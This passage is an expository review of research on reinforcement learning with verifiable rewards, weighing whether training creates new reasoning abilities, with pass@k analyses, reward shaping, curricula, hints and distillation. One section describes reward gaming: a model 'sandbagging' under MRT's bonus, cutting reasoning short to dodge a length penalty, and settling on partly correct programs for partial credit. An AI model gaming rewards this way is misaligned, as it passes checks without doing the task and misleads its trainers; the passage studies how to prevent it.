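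The Countdown result is harder to dismiss, but its meaning is less clear. The GRPO model solved 19.1% of the harder puzzles in one attempt and only 24.0% in 128, so it was giving nearly the same answers over and over. Random guessing might do as well. Four different numbers can form 7,680 expressions, counting every order, choice of operations and placement of brackets. If 20 of them hit the target, random guessing would find one within 128 attempts 28% of the time. A large part of the gain may therefore come from avoiding a collapse that GRPO had caused.

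The shaping also gave the model many more chances to find a solution. The model made eight attempts at each puzzle and had to give ten short answers at each of six cuts in every attempt, which added 480 checked answers per group. A Countdown answer is a single line, so the model could sometimes get one right with little reasoning. To separate this effect from the penalty for early answers, Gai and colleagues ran a version that applied the shaping only to correct attempts, and it still gained 24.0 points over GRPO.

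Even that gain is surprisingly large for such a small adjustment. On the harder puzzles η was 0.01, so the shaping could change an advantage by at most 0.009, whereas a lone success in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65. When all the attempts in a group get the same reward, the shaping is the only source of advantage, so it may have had its effect in those groups. But the GRPO baseline also seems unstable, since its accuracy on the harder puzzles is 19.1% in the main results and about 30% in the appendix. Several runs of each method would show how much of the 42 points is due to the shaping.

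The reasoning improved along with the scores. On the harder puzzles, the share of solutions with at least one flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5%, and among correct solutions it fell from 23.5% to 9.2%. This is evidence against the suspicion that a model could earn the bonus by opening with useless text to make its early forced answers wrong.

### Gaming the extra reward

Ai and colleagues argue that something like this happened with MRT. As they describe it, MRT gives each segment a bonus proportional to R − Φ(s_k), so a segment that starts from a worse position gets a larger bonus if the attempt succeeds. Suppose one successful attempt has segments starting at potentials of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and another has segments starting at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8. The bonuses add up to 1.5 for the first attempt and 1.9 for the second, although the second attempt's position got worse partway through. Ai and colleagues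 call this "sandbagging", because a model could worsen its own position to collect a reward for recovering. If the bonus were based on changes in potential instead, both attempts would total 0.8.

The evidence is how often the potential fell from one cut to the next. That frequency declined steadily during training under SHAPE, but under MRT it fluctuated and jumped late in the run.

The accusation is weaker than it looks. Both first segments started at 0.2 and got the same bonus of 0.8, and the extra 0.4 goes to the segment that recovered. On average, a segment that goes astray gets a smaller bonus, because fewer attempts succeed from 0.1 than from 0.5. The −Φ(s_k) in the formula is a baseline of the kind described above, so it can't favour one next step over another. Sandbagging would increase the reward only if the training program added up the bonuses and credited the total to the whole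 attempt. Gai and colleagues also describe MRT differently, as rewarding the change in accuracy from each block of reasoning, and under that rule a wrong turn would reduce the reward. The late jumps could reflect unstable training instead. Elsewhere in their paper, Ai and colleagues call MRT's reward "not hackable".

A model can also exploit SHAPE's own length penalty. When Ai and colleagues let the discount fall to 0.7 instead of 0.9, solutions became much shorter and accuracy fell. They conclude that the model was cutting its reasoning short to avoid the penalty.

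Partial credit provides a clearer case of gaming. *COBALT* (2026) trains models to write a program over several rounds, with test results in between. In preliminary studies, a reward equal to the share of tests passed taught the models to keep producing partly correct programs. The final version uses a staged reward for correctness and adds a tenth of the difference between the new program's pass rate and the best earlier pass rate. Dropping from 50% of the tests to 20% subtracts 0.03, and climbing back to 50% adds nothing, so a model can't increase its reward by getting worse first.

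Developers can also give no partial credit when certain failures occur. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), a model edits existing software, and its reward is the share of requested changes that work. Meeting 3 of 12 requirements earns 0.25. But if the edit breaks anything that worked before, the reward is 0, even if all 12 requirements are met, so the model can't earn reward by breaking old functions to add new ones. The drawback is that an edit that breaks one minor function gets the same score as an edit that does nothing. If every attempt in a group breaks something, they all score 0, and GRPO again has nothing to learn from.

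## How practice on solvable problems brings unsolved ones within reach

A model rewarded only for correct answers learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. But it also practises on thousands of other problems, and what it learns from them can make the failed one easier.

### How an update carries over

A network uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update that follows a success on problem x also changes the model's chance of solving problem y. For a small update of size η, the change is approximately

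change in log P(y) ≈ η × ∇J(x) · ∇log P(y)

P(y) is the model's chance of solving y. ∇J(x) is the direction in which practice on x moves the parameters, and ∇log P(y) is the direction that would most improve the chance of solving y. The dot product multiplies the two directions parameter by parameter and adds up the results. Practice on x makes the model better at y if the total is positive, which means the directions are broadly the same, and worse at y if the total is negative, which means they are broadly opposed.

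The formula contains no reward for y, so practice on x can raise the model's chance of solving y even if it has never solved y, as long as y depends on something that practice on x improves. Because the formula gives the change in the logarithm of that chance, each change multiplies the chance, and a tiny chance can grow very quickly.

### Twenty unreliable steps

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model has a 60% chance of getting each step right, regardless of how it does on the others. Its chance of getting all 20 right is 0.6^20, or about 0.004%. The table shows how this chance rises as each step becomes more reliable.

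| Chance per step | One attempt | At least one success in 8 attempts | At least one success in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.004% | 0.03% | 0.9% |
| 70% | 0.08% | 0.6% | 18% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 8.9% | 95% |
| 90% | 12% | 65% | about 100% |

When the model gets each step right 90% of the time, it solves the problem in about one attempt out of eight, although it could already do every step before this practice. Because the chain is long, even raising the success rate on each step from 60% to 61% increases the chance of solving the whole problem by 39%.

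The model could hardly learn this from the long problem, because with a 60% chance of getting each step right, only about one in 3,400 groups of eight attempts would contain a success. But it would solve a two-step problem made of the same kind of steps 36% of the time, and 97% of groups would contain a success. Practice on short problems can therefore make the steps more reliable until the model starts to solve the long problem occasionally. At 80% per step, about one in 11 groups on the long problem would contain a success.

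Practice on solvable problems doesn't bring an unsolved problem within reach if that problem needs a step the model almost never takes. If the model gets each of 19 steps right 90% of the time but takes the remaining step only once in 100,000 attempts, it will solve the problem about once in 740,000 attempts. Making the other 19 steps perfect would only raise that to once in 100,000.

Real problems are less regular. Some steps are harder than others, and a model may notice and correct a mistake. How the steps fit together also matters. *How Does RL Induce Skill Composition?*, a study of the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, found that models learned shallow solutions, which divide the work evenly between sub-problems, before deep and lopsided ones. Solutions nested mostly on the right stayed unreliable, even when they were no deeper than some nested on the left.

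### Practice on single steps only

Wang and colleagues tested the multiplication argument in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* by training models on single steps and testing them on chains of two to five steps. They invented notations for four mathematical systems so that the models could not have memorised the answers. One system describes movements along a line, each with a direction and a distance in base 7, written with the letters a to g for the digits 0 to 6. For example, FWD (ad) + BACK (ef) means 3 − 33 = −30, so the answer is BACK (ec). The other systems use three wheels of letters, knitting instructions that cancel each other out, and the moves of a Rubik's Cube.

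Six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, the largest with 12 billion parameters, each went through 100 GRPO updates on 12,800 single-step problems. They were tested before and after training on 800 longer problems. Of the test problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least one in eight afterwards, and the average rate among these was 60%. Luck can't explain a rise from 0 in 128 to 16 or more in 128.

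The product of a model's success rates on the separate steps also predicted its success on the whole problem fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. That fits the explanation, but it doesn't show why the steps became more reliable. The average reward started near zero, so at first the models failed even most single-step problems. Answers had to match the expected notation exactly, so part of the improvement may have come from learning that notation. A model that learned only the notation would also have improved on steps and whole problems together.

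Training greatly improved the Llama and Gemma models on steps they had been bad at, but made them worse at some they had already mastered. The Qwen models mostly avoided these losses. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to training for the highest average reward, which allows one skill to get worse if others improve more.

It is debatable whether making old steps more reliable gives a model a new ability. The model could already do each step, so the change is only redistribution at that level, but it can be creation, in the sense used here, if it moves a whole problem into the solvable set. Someone who plays each bar of a sonata correctly 60% of the time can't play the sonata. Once she could get through it, most people would say she had learned to play it, although no bar was new to her.

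The data from Wang and colleagues don't show how many of their gains meet the stricter standard of 256 attempts. In their example, a model has a 0.3 chance of getting each of five steps right, so its chance of getting all five right is 0.0024. That model would fail all of 128 attempts 73% of the time, but it would succeed at least once in 256 attempts 46% of the time. Some of the "impossible" problems may therefore have been like problem B.

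### Combining skills

The multiplication argument assumes that a model that can do each step will also try to do the steps in sequence. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that this isn't always true.

The researchers invented 25 functions that change a string of characters, for example by reordering or filtering it, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does. The model wrote solutions while it could see the definitions, and they then trained it on its correct solutions with the definitions removed. In a second stage, the model practised with GRPO and saw only the names. A problem might be to apply func_16 to a string, or to apply func_15 to the output of func_16. The researchers divided the functions into two sets, trained the model on combinations from one and tested it on combinations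 from the other, so it could not pass the test by memorising particular pairs.

After practising on single functions, the model solved about 90% of single-function problems, but fewer than 25% of problems with two functions and almost none with three. If combining functions had been automatic, it would have solved about 81% of the two-function problems and 73% of the three-function ones. After practising on two-function problems, the model solved 64% of new two-function problems, close to 30% of those with three functions and about 15% of those with four, although it had never practised on problems with more than two.

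The scores on longer chains are still lower than multiplying the per-function accuracies predicts. A score of 64% on pairs implies about 80% per function, which would give 51% for three functions and 41% for four. Before training, many failures came from ignoring a function or misunderstanding how the functions were connected. After training, those errors were much rarer, and 55% of failures came from getting a single function wrong.

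Reinforcement learning also mattered. When Yuan and colleagues instead trained the model to copy its own correct solutions to the same two-function problems, it solved only 15% of new two-function problems and never more than 2.6% of three-function problems. The ability to combine skills also carried over to Countdown. After practice on the string problems, a model that already had the basic Countdown skills solved 35% of puzzles at the third level of difficulty, though it had never practised on any that required combining skills.

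One-attempt scores alone don't prove that the model gained an ability. Before the second stage raised its scores, the model already solved about 5% of problems with three functions and 1% of those with four. If it had a 1% chance of solving each four-function problem on every attempt, it would solve about 92% of them within 256 attempts. But the 1% average could also come from solving a few problems fairly often and most never. Yuan and colleagues found that pass@k rose substantially on difficult problems where it had been near zero, which is better evidence that the model gained an ability.

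Wang and colleagues' models learned to solve chains without practising on them, perhaps because their chains were easier to recognise than those in the string experiment. Adding several elements in a row looks like ordinary arithmetic, which is common in any language model's training data. The Llama model in the string experiment had also just been trained on single functions, which may have taught it to stop after one.

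In mathematics, practice on separate skills often fails to carry over. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of skills, without any problem that needed both. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but almost always failed on problems that required both. On problems that called for a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models didn't combine the skills because nothing in the training rewarded doing so.

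*Select and Improve* (2026) found that such a reward isn't always enough. Its problems chained calculations over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. The model could do the calculations separately, but reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts didn't improve its performance on them unless it had earlier seen worked examples with two parts, in which case it improved substantially.

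The two studies may conflict because their training started at different difficulties. Yuan and colleagues let their model practise on chains of two, which it could sometimes solve. A model that can't combine two parts will hardly ever earn a reward for combining three to five. If starting difficulty does explain the conflict, developers should start with the shortest problems that require combining. They may not need much separate practice on the parts, since *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the individual skills.

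### Problems slightly too long for the model

Nobody outside the developer knows which problems an ordinary language model saw in pre-training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, removed this uncertainty by training small models from scratch on problems they had generated themselves. The models had 100 million parameters and learned from 10 billion tokens of word problems. A typical problem describes how the numbers of schools in several invented cities depend on each other, and the model has to work out one of the numbers.

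The researchers first trained the model on problems with two to ten arithmetic operations. They then used GRPO to train copies of it, each on 200,000 problems from one of four ranges: 7 to 10 operations, 9 to 12, 11 to 14, or 17 to 20. A program compared every step of a solution with the known structure of the problem, and an answer counted only if all the necessary steps were right. This rule excluded lucky guesses, which distort many AIME results.

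On problems with up to ten operations, reinforcement learning improved one-attempt accuracy but never pass@128, since the base model already solved nearly all of them within 128 attempts. The base model sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost never solved those with 15 to 20. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on both of these groups by up to 42 points.

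The gain on problems requiring 15 to 20 operations is some of the clearest evidence that practice on solvable problems can create an ability. The GRPO training contained no problems of that length, the base model had almost never solved one in 128 attempts, and the scoring accepted only valid reasoning. However, the longer problems only required more steps of the same kinds.

This worked only when the practice problems were of the right difficulty. On problems with 7 to 10 operations, the reward soon stopped rising because the model had little left to learn. On problems with 17 to 20, the reward stayed flat, as one would expect when nearly every group of attempts fails. Zhang and colleagues recommend practising at the "edge of competence", on problems that a model usually fails in one attempt but solves within several, and choosing new ones as the model improves.

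They think this reconciles the two camps. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and code, which the base models had already seen a lot of, so there was little to add. That is plausible for easy benchmarks but less so for AIME, where a base model can fail about half the problems even with 256 attempts. The obstacle there may have been the practice problems, because training sets such as MATH and GSM8K are mostly much easier than AIME, and a model can master them without much practice near its limit.

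A second experiment varied what the model had seen before reinforcement learning. The problems came in two settings with the same arithmetic but different stories. The initial training included problems with 2 to 20 operations from the first setting, but only two-operation problems from the second. The researchers then trained the model with GRPO on both settings equally, at all lengths. When the second setting made up none or 0.1% of the initial training, the model did not learn to solve problems in that setting. At 1%, it improved even on those with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

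In another version, 0.1% was enough when those few examples covered all lengths, so 1% is not a general threshold. With those examples, the model improved in the rare setting even if GRPO never used that setting. The model needed some starting knowledge of the setting, which reinforcement learning could extend to longer problems but did not supply.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a shaped reward that gave one-fifth of the weight to the final answer and four-fifths to the share of correct steps. Rewards that counted the steps improved one-attempt accuracy on problems with 15 to 20 operations by four to five points. The program had the correct value of every step, so a model could not earn credit for a step that only looked convincing, but few real mathematics problems come with such a check.

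### Too much practice on solved problems

If practice near the limit is so useful, much of ordinary training is wasted on problems the model can already solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* argues this from the formula for pass@k. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts and its true success rate is 1/8, the chance that 256 attempts all fail is (7/8)^256, or about one in 700 trillion. The problem already counts as solvable, so further practice on it can't add it to the solvable set.

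The slope of the pass@k curve, k(1 − p)^(k−1), measures how much a small increase in the chance p raises pass@k. When k is 256, the slope is 256 at p = 0 and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ at p = 1/8. Judged by pass@256, nearly all the useful updates are therefore on problems with no success in the group.

The estimate of 1/8 is too high for some problems. A problem like B, whose pass@256 is only 54%, can also produce one success in eight attempts. But most problems that do so are much easier than B, so the argument holds for most updates.

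Those updates still do harm, because they strengthen the solutions the model already favours and weaken rarer ones. In the paper's experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 passes. The share of training weight on problems the model solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, the average one-attempt score on OlympiadBench and Minerva rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

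The fall is a net loss of 114 problems out of 976. After two passes, the model had solved 70 new problems. By the end, it solved only 38 new ones and no longer solved 152 that it had originally solved.

It is unclear how many of the gains were real. Only three of the final 38 had five or more correct attempts. Over six measurements during training, 134 of the 265 problems that the base model had failed counted as solved at least once, and 68 counted as solved in two consecutive measurements. The overtraining paper treats this repetition as evidence against luck, but it could also happen if the model's chance of solving a problem were small and never changed. With a constant 0.5% chance per attempt, a model would miss a problem in 28% of measurements with 256 attempts and solve it in two consecutive measurements 52% of the time. The 11 problems that reached five correct attempts at some point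 are better evidence, although a few of those could also be luck, since 265 problems were measured six times.

### Learning from failure alone

In another experiment, the model learned only from groups in which all eight attempts had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, with larger declines at higher success rates.

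GRPO could not have done this, because its advantages are zero when every attempt fails. The experiment instead gave each failed attempt a reward of −1 without comparing it with the rest of the group, so the update made all eight attempts less likely. The probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1, so the probability that the failed attempts lose goes to other texts, some of which may be correct.

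Suppose a model uses one wrong method with probability 0.9, another wrong method with probability 0.099 and the right one with probability 0.001. If training cuts the weight of the first to a tenth and leaves the other two in the same proportion, rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 raises the right method to 0.0053. The chance of at least one success in 256 attempts rises from 23% to 74%. This happens because the model uses its most common wrong method less often. It has learned nothing about which method is right, and most of the freed probability has gone to the other wrong one. If the model makes the same mistake on other problems, it may make it less often there too.

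The model never got a positive reward, so it can't have learned the new solutions by repeating successes, and the result is a poor example of the step-by-step improvement described above. The extra variety could also produce more correct answers by luck, since the tests checked only final answers. The group with no successes also includes problems that the model could already solve occasionally. If the model has a 99% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, it still has an 87% chance of failing eight attempts in a row, so much of this training used such problems.

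The paper's reweighted training, whose AIME results appear above, uses the same idea less strictly. To weight each problem, it starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, updates that assumption using the number of successes in eight attempts, and calculates how much a small improvement would add to pass@16 on average. Problems with no successes get 67% of the weight, those with one get 23%, those with two get 7%, and those with three get 2%. The model learns nothing from problems with four or more. The training also multiplies positive rewards by 0.3.

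Assuming that all success rates are equally likely is optimistic for hard problems. It implies that a problem that has failed eight times has a 97% chance of being solved at least once in 256 more attempts. A more pessimistic assumption would change the weights, but problems with no success would still get the most weight.

The table compares this method with simpler changes to the same kind of training. Every trained model except the last used the weaker positive rewards without the new weights.

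| Training | OlympiadBench, 1 attempt | OlympiadBench, 256 attempts | Minerva, 1 attempt | Minerva, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| 20 passes | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
| 5 passes | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| 20 passes, skipping problems solved 6 or more times in 8 | 37.9% | 77.2% | 35.0% | 80.8% |
| Reweighted training | 37.1% | 78.5% | 37.1% | 81.1% |

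Stopping early or skipping well-solved problems recovers much of the loss but lowers one-attempt accuracy by a few points. The reweighted training avoids the loss, but it hardly exceeds the base model on these benchmarks except on AIME, which has 30 problems. The evidence that less practice on solved problems preserves abilities is therefore stronger than the evidence that it creates them. All of this evidence comes from one run per method with 7-billion-parameter models and a single training set.

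### When reinforcement learning only sharpens

Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, argue that the sharpening view is largely right about training in which a model's attempts are shorter than about 8,192 tokens, its practice problems come from a narrow set such as MATH or AIME, and its reward is 1 or 0 for the final answer. Under these conditions, they say, the model can earn higher rewards merely by sharpening, and the easiest way to improve is to repeat whatever already succeeded.

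The limit on length matters because a long attempt can contain several tries. Many models are better at checking an answer than at finding one. Suppose a model finds the right answer in 10% of tries and always recognises it. An attempt with room for two tries then succeeds 19% of the time, and one with room for ten succeeds 65% of the time. Longer attempts therefore earn more reward, and training teaches the model to try, check and revise more often. Setlur and Kumar regard this chaining of skills as how training goes beyond sharpening, because the base model would rarely write such a long and coherent sequence.

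Part of this gain comes from the trained model making several tries within each attempt. With ten tries per attempt, 256 attempts contain 2,560 tries, so the model can solve more problems without being any better at a single try. Showing that chaining adds more than extra tries would require comparing both models at the same total number of tokens, not just the same number of attempts. Chaining could still help in that comparison, because a model that checks its work can learn from a failed try, while separate attempts all start from the beginning.

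The reward is the condition most relevant to shaping. In earlier work, Setlur and Kumar compared a 0/1 reward with a dense reward, which also scores intermediate steps, on hard problems that the model had failed to solve in 256 attempts before reinforcement learning. Training on the dense reward made many of these problems solvable, whereas training on the 0/1 reward rarely did. This supports the idea that the right shaped reward can widen the range of problems a model can solve, and it is more relevant evidence than gains in one-attempt accuracy. However, a model that fails 256 times may still have a small chance of success, so the comparison between the two rewards is more informative than the number of problems gained.

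None of the three conditions makes sharpening inevitable. Zhang and colleagues limited solutions to 1,024 tokens, used one narrow type of problem and got their main results by rewarding only correct answers, yet their models learned to solve longer problems. Yuan and colleagues also used a 0/1 reward. In both studies, the models practised on problems that they could sometimes solve and that shared steps with harder ones. This seems to matter more than any of the three conditions.

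Prolonged reinforcement learning has mixed results. Zhang and colleagues cite one such project, ProRL, as evidence of gains on synthetic reasoning tasks where base models do badly. Wu and colleagues' problem-by-problem comparison supports this for a few tasks, but across all their tests, the ProRL model stopped solving far more problems than it started solving. During longer training, useful skills can spread to more problems, but the model can also settle on a narrower range of solutions.

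### What the strongest models can't show

The best commercial models solve problems that the small models in these studies never solve, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because released models go through several kinds of training. Their developers may have pretrained them on better texts, added worked solutions, run reinforcement learning for much longer, or allowed longer attempts. A high final score doesn't show which of these supplied the ability.

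To find out, a researcher would need to compare the model from just before reinforcement learning with the model after it, giving both many attempts at the same new problems. Even then, she could not tell whether the model had learned a method from its rewards or had seen it before and started using it more often, unless she had access to the earlier training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained their models from scratch.

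The small studies also can't show what a far longer run on a far larger model would do, because they trained models with a few billion parameters for only 100 or 140 updates. A larger model probably starts with more skills and makes fewer mistakes per step, so more unsolved problems should lie just beyond its reach. But it may also have seen more of the methods already, which would leave reinforcement learning less to add. *Ring-Zero*, with a trillion parameters, is a rare run at this scale, but its early gains and later plateau could mean either that the model soon ran out of problems near its limit or that training had only brought out methods it already knew.

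## Hints, worked solutions and teacher models

If a problem needs a step that the model almost never takes, the model may never learn it from practice on other problems. Someone who knows the step can add it to the training in a hint, a worked solution or thousands of solutions by a stronger model. But if the model then solves the problem, the ability may have come from that text rather than the reward.

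### How much a reward can tell a model

Information theory measures in bits how much a message tells its receiver. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The model writes its own attempts, so in ordinary RLVR the reward is the only new information it gets about a problem. If the chance of success is p, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

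bits per attempt. The maximum is 1 bit, when p is 0.5. When p is 0.001, a success carries about 10 bits but hardly ever happens, and a failure carries only 0.0014 bits because it was almost certain. The average is 0.011 bits. For problem C, it is about 0.0000025.

Partial credit over ten tests has 11 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. That extra information made the early progress on the DELTA puzzles possible.

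A worked solution carries far more information than a pass-or-fail reward. The information in a text is −log₂ of the probability the model assigns it, so a 500-token solution whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 carries 500 bits. Most of these bits concern wording rather than mathematics. A decisive step that the model takes once in 100,000 attempts accounts for only about 17 of them, but the model would need roughly 100,000 attempts to get those 17 bits from a pass-or-fail reward.

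These figures are upper limits, and they add up over a run. With 300,000 attempts at problems of the right difficulty, rewards could supply nearly 300,000 bits, so a low rate per attempt doesn't prevent a model from learning a lot.

### Choosing the order of the problems

Ordering problems from easy to hard adds no text, but it can make each reward more informative. If p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, Cai and colleagues give the chance that a group of G attempts contains both a success and a failure as 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G. For eight attempts, this is 99% when p is 0.5 and 0.8% when p is 0.001. A curriculum keeps the model on problems where p is near 0.5 and moves to harder ones as the model improves.

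Cai and colleagues trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds. At the start of each round, they recorded how many attempts the model needed to answer each training problem correctly, up to a limit of 256. They then chose 20 to 43 problems that the model had solved only after more than 32 attempts or not at all, and trained it to copy a teacher model's solutions to them. After that, they trained it with GRPO on problems in a chosen range of difficulty.

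Training did not always go from easy problems to hard ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained first on only the unsolved problems and finally on problems of every difficulty, while Qwen3-8B was trained on the same range of difficulty throughout.

The table gives AIME 2025 scores with 256 attempts per problem and no help from the teacher.

| Model | Before training | Standard RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
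| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 53.3% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.7% | 26.7% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 10.0% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, standard RLVR and the curriculum both scored 23.3% with 32 attempts, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. By 256 attempts, the untrained model had caught up with standard RLVR but not with the curriculum. Averaged over the five models and three benchmarks, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while standard RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The published counts imply that the five models together gained 226 problems and lost 38.

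Luck can't explain an imbalance that large, but the figures are inconsistent. An appendix gives lower curriculum scores in three of the 15 comparisons, including 53.3% instead of 63.3% in the first row above. Using those scores would reduce the average gain to 7.8 points. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the scores before training imply 53 unsolved problems, but the reported count is 86. The other models together still gained 173 problems and lost 33.

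A more serious problem is that three of the five models started below 23%, the expected score for random guessing. The DeepSeek model solved 10% of the problems with 256 attempts at each, although Hochlehnert and colleagues found that an older model of similar size, trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, averaged 39% with one attempt. Many attempts in the curriculum study probably ended without a readable answer, so a few dozen worked solutions could have raised the scores just by teaching the models to finish their answers properly.

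The study also did not include a run with the same ordering but no worked solutions. It therefore supports the whole recipe over standard RLVR, at least for some models, but provides little evidence about the effect of ordering alone. The controlled experiments of Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence for ordering because they did not add solutions.

### Starting from part of a solution

A hint supplies some of the missing text and leaves the rest to the model. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. They first tried to make the model explore more without help, by rewarding varied output or loosening the clipping. Its output became increasingly random, but it solved hardly any more problems than under ordinary training. More variety changes which attempts the model makes but gives it no information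 about which are right.

They then took a human-written solution to each problem and cut it off at several evenly spaced points. The hint was the shortest opening from which the model reached the right answer at least once. If none worked, they used a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. They trained the model with GRPO on an equal mix of problems with and without hints. The hint was part of the prompt, so the updates changed only the probabilities of the text the model wrote after it.

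It isn't obvious why practice with hints should help once the hint is gone. Suppose the hint is the opening of a solution, which the model would write itself once in 100,000 attempts, and the model finishes correctly from there 10% of the time. If practice raises that 10% to 90%, the chance of solving the problem without a hint rises from one in a million to nine in a million. For a larger gain, the model must also become more likely to find the opening, or something equivalent, on its own.

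Qu and colleagues attribute the transfer to reasoning models going back over earlier steps. When the model restates or rederives part of the hint, those sentences are its own output, so a reward makes them more likely. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or mentioning any of the hint. It then solved more problems with hints but fewer without them, as their explanation predicts.

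None of the scores below involve hints. HMMT refers to the February 2025 competition. The easy problems are those the model solved about 30% of the time before training.

| Training | Hard problems, 1 attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, 16 attempts | HMMT, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 77.3% | 53.0% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 81.4% | 63.8% |
| Hard problems with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 82.6% | 67.5% |
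| Hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2% | 25.1% | 83.8% | 60.1% |
| Hard with hints and 1,000 easy problems | 14.0% | 36.4% | 84.3% | 70.4% |

With 16 attempts per problem, hints added 9.6 points on the hard problems, or about 25 more problems solved. But the untrained model solved 7.4% of these "unsolvable" problems when tested again, so some of them resembled problem B. That helps explain why ordinary training on them without hints did so well.

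The model trained on the hard problems, so it may have memorised some answers that it first reached with a hint. AIME and HMMT are fairer tests. With hints and no easy problems, the gains over ordinary training were about a third of a problem on AIME and one problem on HMMT. Adding the easy problems raised the HMMT gain to about three problems. The gain therefore persists without the hint, but the evidence is much stronger for the practised problems than for new ones.

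Adding easy problems without hints made the model much worse at the hard ones. In other experiments, practice on short problems helped models solve longer ones, but those problems shared steps, and two competition problems may have little in common. When Qu and colleagues trained the model on one hard and one easy problem at a time, an unrelated easy problem slowed progress on the hard one more than a closely related one did. They call this "ray interference", in which the updates favour problems that already earn rewards at the expense of those that don't. Adding 1,000 easy problems to 256 hard ones can also leave less practice on each hard problem, which may explain part of the decline.

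Qu and colleagues expect hints to fail on problems that require knowledge the model lacks. An opening that uses an unfamiliar theorem is little help to a model that can't continue from it.

### Adding a teacher's solution to the group

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes LUFFY, a method that goes further by including a complete solution. The model makes seven attempts at each problem, and the training program adds a correct solution by DeepSeek-R1 as the eighth. The update treats all eight as a group, though in this version it does not divide by the standard deviation.

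If all seven of the model's attempts fail, the group mean is 1/8. The teacher's solution gets an advantage of +0.875, and each failed attempt gets −0.125. If three attempts succeed, they and the teacher's solution each get +0.5. If every attempt succeeds, all the advantages are zero. The teacher's solution therefore has the most influence when the model never succeeds.

At first, the update also weighted each of the teacher's tokens by the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of 0.5 got 50 times the weight of one at 0.01, so the update mostly reinforced what the model would have written anyway. Yan and colleagues replaced the probability π in the objective with π/(π + 0.1), which cuts that ratio from 50 to about 1.7. They call this "policy shaping", though it changes the weight of the teacher's tokens and leaves the reward as it was. A token at 0.0001 still gets only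 about an eightieth of the weight of one at 0.01, whereas training a model simply to copy solutions gives every token the same weight.

When Yan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a harder set of problems with ordinary reinforcement learning, its reward fell to zero. With the teacher's solutions, the reward rose steadily, as expected if the solutions supplied successes that the model could not produce.

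The gains also persisted on tests without the teacher. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 23.1% on AIME 2025 after this training and 15.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems. These are one-attempt averages, so they don't show whether the model became able to solve new problems or only solved the same ones more reliably.

### When copying a teacher adds abilities

In distillation, the model learns to predict a teacher's solutions token by token and needs no reward. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*.

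They measure accuracy as pass@1 and capability as pass@256, and they first looked at how reinforcement learning changed each in two small Qwen models. Training on MATH problems raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH500 from 60.6% to 74.2%, while pass@256 went from 97.2% to 97.0%. Success rates rose by 36.6 points on training problems that the model had originally answered correctly in 65 to 128 of 256 attempts, and by 0.5 points on those it had answered correctly in none.

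They argue that training makes the model worse at the hardest problems in exchange for making it better at the rest. Their evidence that it gets worse at the hardest problems is weak. Of 18 test problems that the model had solved one to four times in 256 attempts, three dropped to zero, but two or three would be expected to do so by chance even if the true success rates had not changed.

Another experiment suggests that reinforcement learning did more than repeat the model's existing solutions. When Kim and colleagues trained the original model on its own correct answers, its test accuracy rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they trained it on correct answers from the version that had undergone reinforcement learning, it reached 74.2%, close to that version's own 74.8%. They conclude that the better answers were absent from the original model's distribution, but the comparison shows only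 that these answers were better than its typical correct ones. The original model may occasionally have written equally good answers, and reinforcement learning may have selected them.

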